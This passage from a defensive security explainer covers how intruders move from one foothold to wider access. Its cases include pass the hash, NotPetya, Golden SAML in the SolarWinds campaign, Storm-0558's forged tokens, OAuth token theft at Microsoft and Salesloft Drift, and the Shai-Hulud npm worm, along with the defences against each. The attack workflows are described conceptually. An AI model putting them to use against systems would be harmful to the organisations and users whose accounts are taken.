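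MITRE lists APT1 among the groups known to have passed the hash. It's unclear from the tools how often the group did this, because an intruder can also guess passwords until one produces the stolen hash, then log in normally. Mandiant found that APT1 escalated its rights, explored networks and moved through them in much the same way as other intruders. MITRE records that intruders were still trying to reuse password hashes in 2025, during attacks in Poland that were meant to destroy data.

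### NotPetya

APT1's operators chose each step themselves, but in June 2017 the malware NotPetya, which Microsoft calls Petya, automated the whole cycle. It entered through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-accounting program. Microsoft (2017) saw it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in another 64 countries. It encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, but Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* concluded that its real purpose was destruction.

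On each machine, NotPetya copied credentials from memory and collected saved remote desktop passwords. It searched the local network for machines that accepted file sharing, copied itself to them with the stolen credentials, and started the copy with ordinary administration tools. On servers, it also queried the service that assigns network addresses for a list of machines on other parts of the network. It scheduled each machine to restart 10 to 60 minutes later, so the machine kept spreading the infection until then.

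NotPetya also carried two exploits for flaws in Windows file sharing, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. Microsoft had fixed both flaws 15 weeks earlier. According to a later analysis by Microsoft (2017), the malware tried the exploits on a target only if its other methods had failed. If it found certain programs running on a machine, it didn't use the exploits there.

A software update could therefore stop only part of the attack. Microsoft describes an organisation that had installed the fix on 97% of its machines and was still infected throughout. If it had 1,000 machines, the exploits could have worked on about 30. One administrator's credentials in the memory of any infected machine could have given the attack access to the other 970, because a patched machine still accepts a valid login.

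In the attacks that Microsoft investigated, the malware spread mostly through stolen identities. Microsoft thinks this was probably because many organisations had hurried to install the fix after WannaCry, an earlier outbreak that used EternalBlue. Microsoft gives no counts, and as the maker of the flawed software it had some interest in drawing attention away from the flaws. But its explanation fits how the malware worked. If it is right, the exploits would have mattered more on networks with more unpatched machines.

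### Breaking the chain

Some organisations try to block the administration tools that intruders use to run programs on other machines. Microsoft advises against relying on this, because IT staff need at least one such tool and an intruder with valid credentials can use whichever one is left unblocked. It recommends making credentials harder to steal and less useful once stolen.

The simplest remedy is to give each machine a unique local password. Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS) sets a random password for the local administrator account on each machine and changes it regularly. In the invented network with 800 laptops, a hash stolen from one laptop would then no longer open the other 799. But LAPS doesn't protect domain accounts, such as the IT manager's. It also stores the passwords centrally so that support staff can look them up, which means an intruder who steals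 an account that can read them all regains administrator access to every laptop.

Separate administrator tiers remove the paths from ordinary machines to powerful accounts. An administrator has one account for laptops, another for servers and a third for the domain controllers, and never uses a higher-tier account on a lower-tier machine. The IT manager could still have repaired Marta's printer, but with an account that opens only laptops. An intruder who stole that account could have spread among the laptops but not to the file server or the directory.

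Tiers fail when people make exceptions. Dunagan and colleagues found a powerful account that had to log in to tens of machines. They doubted that anyone could eliminate every dangerous starting point for an intruder, since important administrators have to log in somewhere. Their comparison also suggests that restricting logins achieves little while large groups keep broad access rights.

Many companies keep administrators' passwords in a vault and control who may take them out. SpecterOps (2025) argues that such products could not have stopped Storm-0501, a ransomware group that repeatedly stole credentials until it controlled a victim's domain, then moved into the victim's cloud systems. It says the products control the first use of a credential, but not what happens to the copy that remains on a machine after login. SpecterOps benefits from this argument because it sells software that maps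 attack routes, but the Kerberos ticket on Marta's laptop has the same weakness whether or not her password came from a vault.

Microsoft is also retiring NTLM. Gewida (2026), in *Advancing Windows security*, announced that the next major release of Windows Server and the related desktop versions will block network logins with NTLM by default, though organisations will be able to switch it back on. She wrote in January that NTLM was still widespread, often because older programs depend on it. UA.News' *Microsoft unveils Windows Server 2028 with security by default* reports that the public preview of the new server already prefers Kerberos but doesn't yet block NTLM. Blocking NTLM will stop pass the hash in its original form, but intruders will still be able to steal Kerberos tickets, or use a stolen hash to request one wherever Kerberos accepts the hash as a key.

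Windows can make credentials harder to steal by protecting the memory that holds them. Since Windows 8.1, an optional setting has kept ordinary programs from reading the memory of the login process, even when they run with administrator rights. Credential Guard moves domain credentials into an isolated area that the rest of Windows can't read. According to Splashtop's *How to fix PEAP-MSCHAPv2 Wi-Fi sign-in on Windows 11*, it has been on by default since version 22H2 of Windows 11, but only on eligible devices with Enterprise, Education and some Pro licences. Logging in to a single older machine can still expose an administrator's credentials.

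Credential Guard doesn't protect the hashes of local accounts, so it can't replace unique local passwords. It also can't stop an intruder from recording a password as someone types it. And an intruder with full control of a machine can run a program inside the session of anyone logged in there. Windows then supplies that person's credentials to other machines as usual, so the intruder never has to copy them.

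## How stolen signing keys let intruders forge identities

An intruder who steals a hash or a ticket can act as one person, and usually only if that person has logged in on a machine the intruder controls. With a stolen signing key, the intruder can forge credentials for anyone whose credentials it is used to sign, even if that person has never logged in on such a machine.

### Federated login

Many organisations use federated login, in which their identity provider confirms employees' identities to services that other companies run, such as cloud mail, travel booking and file storage.

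Suppose Marta's company keeps its mail in Microsoft's Office 365 and runs its own login server with Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft program made for this purpose. LogRhythm's *Analysis and Detection of Golden SAML Attacks* describes such a login, which goes roughly like this:

1. Marta opens the Office 365 website and enters her email address.
2. Office 365 recognises the company's domain and sends her browser to the company's login server.
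3. The login server asks for her password and, if the company requires one, a second factor.
4. The login server writes a statement that this user is Marta, signs it with its private key and gives it to her browser, which passes it on to Office 365.
5. Office 365 checks the signature with the matching public key and opens her mailbox.

The statement follows a standard called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), which many other cloud services also accept.

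Office 365 never receives Marta's password, and it doesn't check with the login server that the statement came from there. An intruder who has copied the private key can therefore skip the first three steps and write the statement in step 4 on any computer.

### Golden SAML

Reiner (2017) described this forgery in *Golden SAML*, written for the security company CyberArk, and released a tool that carries it out against Amazon's cloud. The forger chooses the user name, the rights and how long the statement stays valid. Neither a new password nor a second factor stops the forger, because the login server checks both in step 3, which the forger skips.

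The service that receives the statement can add its own checks. Amazon's cloud rejected any statement written more than five minutes earlier, whatever its expiry date. This kept a forger from using one statement for years, but not from writing a new one for each login.

Golden SAML is named after the golden ticket, a forged Kerberos ticket-granting ticket. An intruder who steals the key that domain controllers use to protect these tickets can forge them for any user in the Windows domain. Golden SAML similarly lets an intruder pose as any user to every outside service that trusts the organisation's login server. An intruder who already controls a company's Windows network can use Golden SAML to take over its cloud accounts too.

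Reiner stresses that the technique doesn't rely on a vulnerability in SAML, AD FS or Amazon's cloud, which all check signatures correctly. But the intruder must get the key first. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes in *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* that this may take only the account that runs AD FS or administrator rights on its server. Golden SAML is therefore normally a way for an intruder who is already inside to widen their access.

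### The SolarWinds campaign

Intruders used the technique in 2020, in a campaign that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, though Russia denies responsibility. The campaign is named after SolarWinds, whose program Orion monitors and manages company networks. The intruders put malicious code into Orion before SolarWinds signed the finished program, so the tampered update carried a genuine signature. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) reports that the campaign began in March 2020 or earlier, and that administrators commonly gave Orion very wide rights, which made it a good entry point for intruders.

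The update reached thousands of organisations, according to Semperis (2024), a company that sells identity security. The malicious code contacted a domain controlled by the intruders, who could then choose which victims to send further instructions. They pursued only some of them. Earls (2021) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators the company had notified 60 customers that they were compromised. Reuters' *Microsoft failed to shore up defenses that could have limited SolarWinds hack* (2021) reports at least nine US federal agencies among the victims, and another version of the story mentions about 100 companies. These counts cover different groups and probably overlap, but each is far smaller than the number of organisations that received the update.

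Some victims had no tampered update. CISA found that the intruders had entered some networks by guessing passwords, password spraying, or using poorly secured administrator credentials that worked from the internet. It was also investigating cases with signs of SAML abuse where nobody had found a compromised copy of Orion.

In the networks they cared about, the intruders gained administrator rights and used ordinary Windows tools to look for the AD FS signing certificate. *Making the case for 30 day token signing and token decrypting certificates* (2021) reports that FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, concluded that they stole the certificate with its private key and forged statements for any user they chose. Someone with administrator access to AD FS can also forge statements without stealing the key, by registering a second login server as trusted and signing statements there with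 their own key. Microsoft reported that the intruders had added trusted servers, and CISA believed it had seen the same in one of its own cases.

CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* sets out Microsoft's four-stage account of what followed. The intruders first forged a token for the victim's cloud. They used it to act as a powerful account there and added their own credential to an application the victim had already registered. They then used that credential to get an access token with the application's permissions. Finally, they used the access token to fetch data, often mail, through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read from Microsoft's cloud.

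The intruders could have opened a mailbox directly with a forged statement, but a credential added to an application is an ordinary one that the cloud has on record, and it keeps working after the victim replaces the stolen signing key. Using an application also drew less attention, because applications read mail all the time and some Microsoft licences didn't log such access. The intruders targeted the mailboxes of IT and incident-response staff, among others, and CISA warned victims to discuss their clean-up plans over separate channels. Where it found SAML abuse, CISA advised organisations to treat their whole system of accounts and trust relationships as compromised and to rebuild it.

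Even in this campaign, forgery was a minority method. According to NDTV, Smith told Congress that only about 15% of the victims were harmed through Golden SAML, and that the intruders already had access to those victims' systems. That would be nine victims if he meant the 60 customers Microsoft had notified. Smith had a reason to prefer a low figure because critics were blaming Microsoft. Investigators without old logs may also have missed some forgeries. The figure excludes other kinds of forgery, too. The security company Volexity saw the same group use a stolen secret key to forge a cookie that bypassed Duo, a product that adds a second factor to logins.

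Microsoft and its critics disagreed about whether the technique exposed a flaw in the company's products. Reuters called it a vulnerability, and Senator Ron Wyden's office argued that Microsoft's failure to fix known problems had made the campaign easier. ProPublica reports that Smith assured Congress the intruders had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. Microsoft acknowledged in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for the Record* (2021) that it had known of Golden SAML since CyberArk's 2017 post. Wyden later complained that the company had never warned its customers and had then blamed them for not keeping their keys in protected hardware.

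Smith's description seems right for this one technique. The stolen keys worked because Office 365 checked signatures as designed, so fixing a programming error would not have made them useless. Wyden has the stronger case on the separate question of whether Microsoft should have warned its customers.

### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts around the world. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, and got into the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included experts from private companies.

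The group signed its own tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. The responsible staff got no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

A consumer key should not have opened business mail, because Microsoft signs tokens for business accounts with separate keys. But at customers' request, Microsoft had created a single place where applications could look up the public keys for both kinds of account. It did not adequately update its token-checking software libraries to tell the two kinds of key apart, so Exchange Online, its business mail service, accepted business-account tokens signed with a consumer key. This flaw let the group use the key to open essentially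 any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

Storm-0558 combined forgery with an exploit. If Microsoft's software had checked the type of key, the group could still have forged its way into consumer accounts, but the Board concludes that it would not have reached the State Department or any other business customer.

As far as is known, nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation: a signing system had crashed in 2021, the key had ended up in a snapshot of the system's memory, and the group had reached the snapshot through an engineer's account. Microsoft then could not find any snapshot containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024. The group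 did have access to Microsoft's network in 2021, through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, but Microsoft has no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the key.

This makes it hard to tell what the case shows about how intruders widen their access. The forged token gave the intruders their first access to the State Department, letting them into its mailboxes without first breaking into its network. If they took the key from Microsoft's network, they must have widened their access there, but the record doesn't show whether they used credentials, exploits or something else.

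The State Department noticed the theft before Microsoft did. Its security staff had spent three years watching for strange access to mailboxes, and had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications opening each mailbox with the usual ones. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen credentials or compromised devices. It found that the group was signing its own tokens on 26 June, ten days after the department's call.

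Revoking the key worked, and Microsoft almost immediately saw the group turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. The group also kept trying to use the revoked key. This helped investigators because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every new attempt had to come from the intruders.

### How far one key reaches

| | Golden ticket | Golden SAML | Storm-0558's tokens |
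|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The Windows domain's ticket key | The organisation's token-signing key | Microsoft's 2016 consumer key |
| Whom the intruder can impersonate | Any user in the domain | Any user, at every service that trusts the login server | The owner of almost any Exchange Online mailbox |
| Software flaw needed once the intruder has the key | No | No | Only for business mailboxes |
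| Who can replace the key | The organisation | The organisation | Only Microsoft |

Both campaigns show that a single stolen key can open accounts whose owners did nothing wrong. The FBI told Congressman Don Bacon, one of Storm-0558's victims, that his devices were secure and that a compromise at Microsoft was to blame. A customer in his position could not have kept the intruders out by installing a patch or choosing a better password.

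The two campaigns don't show how often intruders forge credentials, because both were the work of well-resourced espionage groups and became famous for whom they hit. The only incident counts to compare them with are Mandiant's for 2025, in which forged Kerberos tickets were very rare. Forged logins are hard to spot, so they may be more common than those figures suggest. Mathew (2026), in *The 'Ghost' in the Database*, calls Golden SAML one of the most effective ways to forge identities in Microsoft's systems, but bases the article on an attack that Mandiant staff simulated for a client. The simulation shows that the technique still works, but it doesn't show that criminals commonly use it.

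### Keeping the key in hardware

A hardware security module is a device that stores a private key and signs with it on request, without releasing it. Mathew recommends one for AD FS because an intruder with full control of an ordinary login server can copy its signing key. With the module in place, the intruder cannot take the key away and use it to forge statements for months.

An intruder who controls the server may still be able to forge identities by asking the module to sign false statements. They can also bypass the module by registering a second trusted server, as in the SolarWinds campaign. Mathew therefore advises companies to guard login servers as strictly as domain controllers, with separate administrator accounts and dedicated machines for managing them. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional modules may not handle the number of signatures the largest providers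 need, and asks those providers to at least use isolated storage that releases as little key material as possible.

Some organisations move their logins to a cloud identity provider so that they no longer have to guard an AD FS server and the key on it. Forgery is still possible, because in 2024 Semperis announced a variant, "Silver SAML", that works against applications whose users log in through Microsoft's cloud service, Entra ID.

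### Replacing keys regularly

A stolen key is useful only while other services trust it. Reiner listed the lack of automatic renewal among the forger's advantages, but Microsoft says AD FS renews its signing certificates by default as they near expiry. But by default they typically last a year, which is long enough for an espionage campaign. *Making the case for 30 day token signing and token decrypting certificates* argues for replacing them every month. Its author had recommended longer lives when administrators set up most trust relationships by hand. The Board also suggests that cloud providers replace keys monthly, and wants the process automated because Microsoft stopped its manual replacements after they caused an outage.

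Replacing signing keys often limits how long a stolen key stays useful, but an intruder who is still on the server can steal the next key too. In Mandiant's simulated attack, the client had switched off automatic renewal and installed a new certificate by hand. The testers first recovered the old key from the AD FS database, but Entra ID rejected what they signed with it because the key had been replaced. They then found the current key elsewhere on the same server and used it to forge a login as a global administrator, which Entra ID accepted.

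In an emergency, Microsoft tells administrators to create two new signing certificates, because Entra ID keeps information about the previous one. CISA points victims to instructions for resetting the Kerberos ticket key twice. Neither step removes credentials that intruders have already added to cloud applications, so the victim has to search for those separately.

A provider can also limit how many accounts each key covers. Microsoft signed the tokens of all its consumer customers with a single key. The Board recommends separate keys for separate customers where possible, so that a thief who gets one key can forge identities at only one customer.

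### Comparing the logs

A genuine federated login leaves two records, one at the login server that signed the identity statement and one at the service that accepted it. A forged statement leaves a record only at the service. Entra ID records it as a normal login, according to Mathew, so an organisation has to compare the two logs and look for logins at the service that have no matching record at the login server.

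CISA lists other signs that a token may be forged, including a lifetime of 24 hours where most organisations allow one hour, identical times for issue and first use, and missing details about the second factor. These signs expose careless forgers, but a careful one can write the organisation's usual values into the token. To create a matching record on the login server, however, the forger needs continued access to that server.

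The comparison fails if either log is missing. In 2021, Microsoft's standard licences kept audit records for 90 days, and the more expensive ones kept them for a year. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion on 13 December 2020. An agency with a standard licence that began searching that day would have had records back only to mid-September, although the campaign had begun by March. Upgrading then would not have helped, because the longer retention applied only to new records. The Commerce Department had a similar problem in 2023, when Microsoft switched on better logging after the theft but could not supply the earlier entries.

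Customers also can't make the comparison when the provider does the signing. In the Storm-0558 case, only Microsoft knew which tokens its systems had issued. The Board recommends that providers keep a database of every token they issue and refuse any token that isn't in it, so that the comparison happens before access is granted. Google has rebuilt its login system to work this way as far as possible. The Board notes that the method can't protect outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, which are the services federated login is meant for.

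## How stolen tokens and keys open cloud services

An intruder needs a signing key to forge a credential, and few ever get one. Genuine tokens are much easier to find, because cloud services constantly fetch data from each other and every program that does this has to store a token or key. An intruder who copies one may be able to use it to download a whole customer database.

### How an application gets a token

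Suppose Marta's company starts using an expenses application that collects receipts from employees' mailboxes. Marta could give it her mail password, but then it could also send mail in her name, and she would have to change the password to get rid of it. OAuth, the standard behind bearer tokens, lets her grant a narrower permission:

1. Marta clicks "connect mailbox". The application sends her browser to the mail provider with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. Here the only scope is reading mail.
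2. The provider asks for her password and second factor, then shows her the list.
3. She consents, and the provider sends her browser back to the application with a code that works once and expires within minutes.
4. The application sends the code to the provider, along with a secret that identifies the application. It gets back an access token and usually a refresh token.
5. The application attaches the access token to each request for mail. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the request.
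6. When the access token expires, often after an hour, the application exchanges the refresh token for a new one.

Marta takes part only in the first three steps. After that, the application can keep renewing its access even when her laptop is off. This is called offline access, and Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) warns that it lets an application reach data without two-factor authentication.

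A thief with the access token starts at step 5. The provider checked the password and second factor in step 2 and does not check them again, so the thief can read Marta's mail until the token expires. A stolen refresh token lasts longer, but many providers also require the application's secret before they issue a new access token. Changing Marta's password cancels the tokens at only some providers.

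Administrators can also give an application its own permissions, which involve no user. The application then logs in with its own secret or certificate and may be able to read every mailbox in the company.

### Stealing a session

A stolen session cookie, like an access token, works without a password or second factor. Intruders can copy cookies from the browser's files with an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords and session data. They can also intercept a session as it begins. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* describes several such methods, citing a report by the security company Elastic.

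A phishing site can steal a login session by relaying everything between the victim and the real login page. The victim types a password and completes the second factor, the real site accepts both, and the relay keeps the resulting session cookie. Passkeys prevent this because they work only at the real site's address, but they don't protect a cookie that someone copies after login.

Another method uses a login meant for devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions. The intruder starts a login on their own machine, receives a short code and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real sign-in page. The victim then approves the request, which logs the intruder in. In a case Elastic investigated, the intruder then registered a virtual device to keep access.

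### Why intruders look for machine identities

Every script, integration and automatic build needs its own identity, so a company can easily have more of these identities than employees. Many of the keys these programs use stay valid for years. A company normally closes an employee's account when they leave, but no similar event prompts it to retire a program's key. Replacing a key also means finding everything that uses it, and a mistake can interrupt operations such as payroll.

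Their permissions also tend to be broad, because whoever sets up an integration often doesn't know exactly what it will need. Microsoft advises administrators to look hardest at privileges held by identities that are unknown or no longer used.

Misuse is also hard to spot. An employee who downloads 10,000 records at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address should set off an alarm, but a backup program may do the same thing routinely.

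Intruders can profit from some stolen keys without breaking into anything else. Mandiant dealt with several thefts of access to AI services in 2026. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst case they reached $1 million in total, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an intruder used an API key belonging to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for about three weeks. METR valued the credits used at about $600,000.

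### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft detected the group in its own corporate systems on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the breach a week later. Its guidance describes the intrusion in enough detail to separate the stages:

1. Entry: the group guessed the password of an old test account by password spraying. The account had no second factor and belonged to a test tenant, a section of Microsoft's cloud separate from the one its staff used.
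2. First expansion: from there, the group took over an old test application that had elevated access to the corporate environment.
3. Second expansion: it created more OAuth applications, and a new user account in the corporate environment to consent to them.
4. Third expansion: it used the test application to grant the new applications a role called "full_access_as_app", which opens mailboxes in Exchange Online.
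5. The group then logged in as these applications and read staff mail.

Microsoft describes no exploit at any stage. The group tried only a few passwords on a few accounts and sent its traffic through addresses that households also use, so that the failed logins would not stand out. It also created its own applications, which gave it backup access because they would have kept working if Microsoft had closed the test account.

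Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reports that the victims included some of Microsoft's senior leaders. Microsoft said a very small percentage of its corporate mailboxes were affected, but gave no number. It also began notifying other organisations the group had targeted. In March 2024, it said the group was trying to use secrets found in the stolen mail and had accessed some of Microsoft's source code.

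Microsoft says its current policies would require a second factor on such an account. That would have blocked this entry, but giving the test application its rights seems the more serious mistake, because an intruder who got into the test tenant another way could have reached the same mailboxes.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave access to their data.

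The intruders got in through Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing source code. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that they had access to the account between March and June 2025, and that they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then moved into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft did not explain how they got into the GitHub account or from there into the Amazon environment, so either step may have involved an exploit.

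With the tokens, the intruders could log in to the customers' Salesforce databases. They were extending access they already had, but each customer would record an entry through a compromised supplier. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts took place between 8 and 18 August. The intruders searched the stolen records for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, so the researchers concluded that credentials were the main target.

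Austin Larsen of Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to CyberScoop. Fewer may have lost data. Salesloft first said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. Google then found that the intruders had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

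Cloudflare (2025), which runs security and delivery services for websites, published the most detailed account by a victim. The intruders logged in to its Salesforce database on 12 August with Drift's credential and spent the next few days learning how it was organised. On 16 August they counted the support cases. The next day they switched to a different IP address and exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

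Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for passwords or keys, but some customers paste them into support messages anyway. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all in the last week of August, at least nine days after the theft, and saw no suspicious activity with any.

It's unclear how far the intruders got with the keys they found. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed in AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) that the data contained victims' secrets. The intruders had begun testing keys by 9 August, three days before they logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database. That day they tried a Cloudflare customer's API token, which Cloudflare thinks may have come from another Drift victim. The attempt failed because the token was invalid.

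### Shai-Hulud

The Drift intruders explored at least one database by hand for days, whereas the Shai-Hulud worm stole credentials and spread automatically. It appeared in September 2025 on npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. Developers upload new versions of their packages with a publishing token, which is often stored in a file on their computer or on a server that builds their software.

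The worm infected a developer's machine when the developer installed a tampered package, because npm lets packages run scripts during installation. It then searched the machine for secrets with TruffleHog, a free tool that the Drift intruders also used. If it found a publishing token, it expanded its access by logging in to npm as the developer, adding itself to the developer's other packages and publishing them as updates. Anyone who then installed one of the updates could be infected too.

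The worm also copied GitHub tokens and keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and posted stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could find them. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages that month. The number of affected developers and companies is harder to determine, since one developer may own dozens of packages and thousands of people may install each one. A second version spread in November.

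The worm spread like an identity snowball in an office network, but used publishing tokens instead of Windows logins. It needed no software flaw, because npm accepted each upload as the work of the package's owner. It is less clear how the first developer's account was compromised.

### Speed and automation in 2026

Intruders often use stolen logins within minutes. Elastic examined 27 confirmed infostealer cases on its customers' computers and found that intruders logged in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. In 12 of the cases, a fake verification page had persuaded the victim to copy and run a malicious command. At one healthcare organisation, the malicious code was running about 16 seconds after the victim followed the page's instructions.

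Twenty-seven cases from one company's customers are a small sample, so a few very fast or slow logins could shift the average a lot. But even if the typical delay were an hour, most IT departments would struggle to notice the infection and reset the passwords in time.

Google described a more automated operation in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to create a system of several AI agents. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) adds that the campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed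 technical problems and changed internet addresses without help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own cloud.

This campaign is good evidence that intruders can now collect credentials very quickly. It is much weaker evidence of how they expand inside a network, because the agents were looking for software weaknesses they could use to attack outside organisations. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, called it a mass exploitation campaign.

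Google separately found an exposed server running a system called Recon, with a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Google didn't connect this finding to the six-hour one, and the press accounts don't say how long the secrets on the server took to collect.

As of the September report, Google had not seen criminals use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets, but by November it had. Help Net Security describes a server whose agents compared web application code before and after a security update, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it with no human involved.

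Intruders in two other operations used automation to steal cloud credentials. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608 inside a large-scale automated credential harvesting operation targeting web applications* describes intruders who exploited a flaw in web applications on at least 766 machines, then ran a tool that gathered SSH keys and cloud tokens. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes intruders who used language models to help harvest credentials and went from a developer's machine to full control of a cloud environment in less than 72 hours.

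### Shorter lives, narrower scopes and revocation

Organisations can make stolen tokens less useful by limiting how long they last and what they open, by cancelling them, or by tying them to a key that the thief doesn't have. None of these would have stopped all three intrusions:

| Remedy | Midnight Blizzard | Salesloft Drift | Shai-Hulud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetimes | No. The group's own applications could request new tokens | Partly. The intruders would have had less time to explore | Only on machines with no valid token when the worm ran |
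| Narrow scopes | Yes, if the test application had had no rights in the corporate environment | Partly. Drift's token could have excluded support cases | It would have spread more slowly |
| Revocation | Yes, if Microsoft had removed the old application beforehand | Too late for the known thefts | It would have stopped further uploads with the revoked tokens |
| Tokens bound to a key | No | Probably, if the key was out of the intruders' reach | No, if the worm could use the key on the developer's machine |

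Short token lifetimes do little to stop an intruder who is ready to act. The export from Cloudflare's database took a small fraction of an hour, so a one-hour token would have been enough for it. But the intruders needed five days of access to prepare the export, and with one-hour tokens that they couldn't renew, they would have had to keep returning to Drift's systems for new ones.

Developers can go further and keep no publishing token at all by using trusted publishing, in which npm gives the build service a token for a single upload that expires soon afterwards. A worm that searches a developer's laptop then finds no token to publish with. The build service becomes the weak point, because npm trusts whatever it uploads. In the 72-hour case, the intruders abused a similar trust relationship between a build service and a cloud platform.

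Narrow scopes would have helped most at Microsoft. They would also have slowed the Shai-Hulud worm, because a stolen token that covers one package lets the worm infect only that package, rather than all 20 that a developer might maintain. For Drift, the benefit depends on what access the chatbot needed. Cloudflare used it to let website visitors get in touch, which doesn't obviously require permission to read every support case.

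Revocation can take effect more slowly than administrators expect. Many services check an access token's signature themselves, without checking with the provider that the token is still valid. Cancelling the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token may keep working until it expires, so shorter access token lifetimes make revocation take effect sooner.

Revoking a stolen token usually depends on someone noticing the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August 2025, two days after the last theft that Google dated and three days after the intruders exported Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare later replaced the secrets for all the services connected to its Salesforce database, and now does so every week.

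### Tokens bound to a key

Two internet standards require an application to prove that a token was issued to it, which ordinary bearer tokens don't require. One of them, RFC 8705, published in 2020, ties the token to a certificate. When the application connects to the provider, it proves that it holds the certificate's private key, and the provider records a fingerprint of the certificate in the token. The service that holds the data accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.

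RFC 9449, published in 2023, does this without certificates, using a method called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). The application creates a public and a private key, and the provider ties the token to the public key. For every request, the application signs a short statement with the private key. The statement contains the kind of request, the address it's sent to, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token. A thief who copies only the token can't sign new statements. A copied statement works only briefly, and only for the same kind of request to the same address. The service can also reject a statement if it has seen its number before.

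In the Drift intrusion, the outcome would have depended on where Salesloft kept the private key. If it had been in the same cloud storage as the tokens, the intruders could have taken both. If it had been in a hardware module, they would have had to send their requests from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing them.

Binding tokens to keys wouldn't have hindered Midnight Blizzard, because the group registered its own applications and could have bound their tokens to its own keys. It wouldn't have stopped Shai-Hulud either, which ran on the developers' machines and could have requested signatures as the developers' own tools do. A key that signs only when the developer touches a button would have stopped Shai-Hulud there, but not on a build server that publishes with nobody present.

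Both standards also need support from the application that holds the token and the service that accepts it. Salesloft could not have protected its customers this way on its own, because Salesforce would have had to reject any request without the proof.

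## When intruders use exploits and when they use identities

Short-lived tokens and tokens bound to a key make stolen identities less useful, but an intruder can still look for a software flaw to exploit. Whether an exploit or a stolen identity is the better choice at a given step depends on how much effort each takes to prepare, how likely it is to succeed, how likely it is to raise an alarm, and how much access it gives.

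### Four quantities

Stolen identities usually take less work to prepare than exploits. To use an exploit, an intruder has to know what software the target runs, find a flaw in that version, and write or obtain code that works against it. This may take minutes if someone has already published the code, or weeks for a skilled team if nobody has found a flaw yet. To use a password stored in a script on a machine they already control, the intruder only has to find it.

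Exploits and stolen identities can both fail. The owner may have fixed the flaw or changed the password, and a badly made exploit may crash the program it attacks.

An exploit is often easier to notice than the use of a stolen identity. Security software may react to a crash, or to a web server that suddenly starts running commands, but there is little for it to detect when the IT manager's account logs in from the IT manager's usual machine. The intruder loses this advantage by using an account in a way its owner never would, for instance by trying Marta's password on 40 servers in a minute.

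The access gained varies most from case to case. An exploit typically gives control of one program or one machine, while the IT manager's credentials give access to every machine in the domain. Marta's credentials give access to very little, though, and an intruder could take full control of her laptop with an exploit against Windows but not with her password.

### A path of five steps

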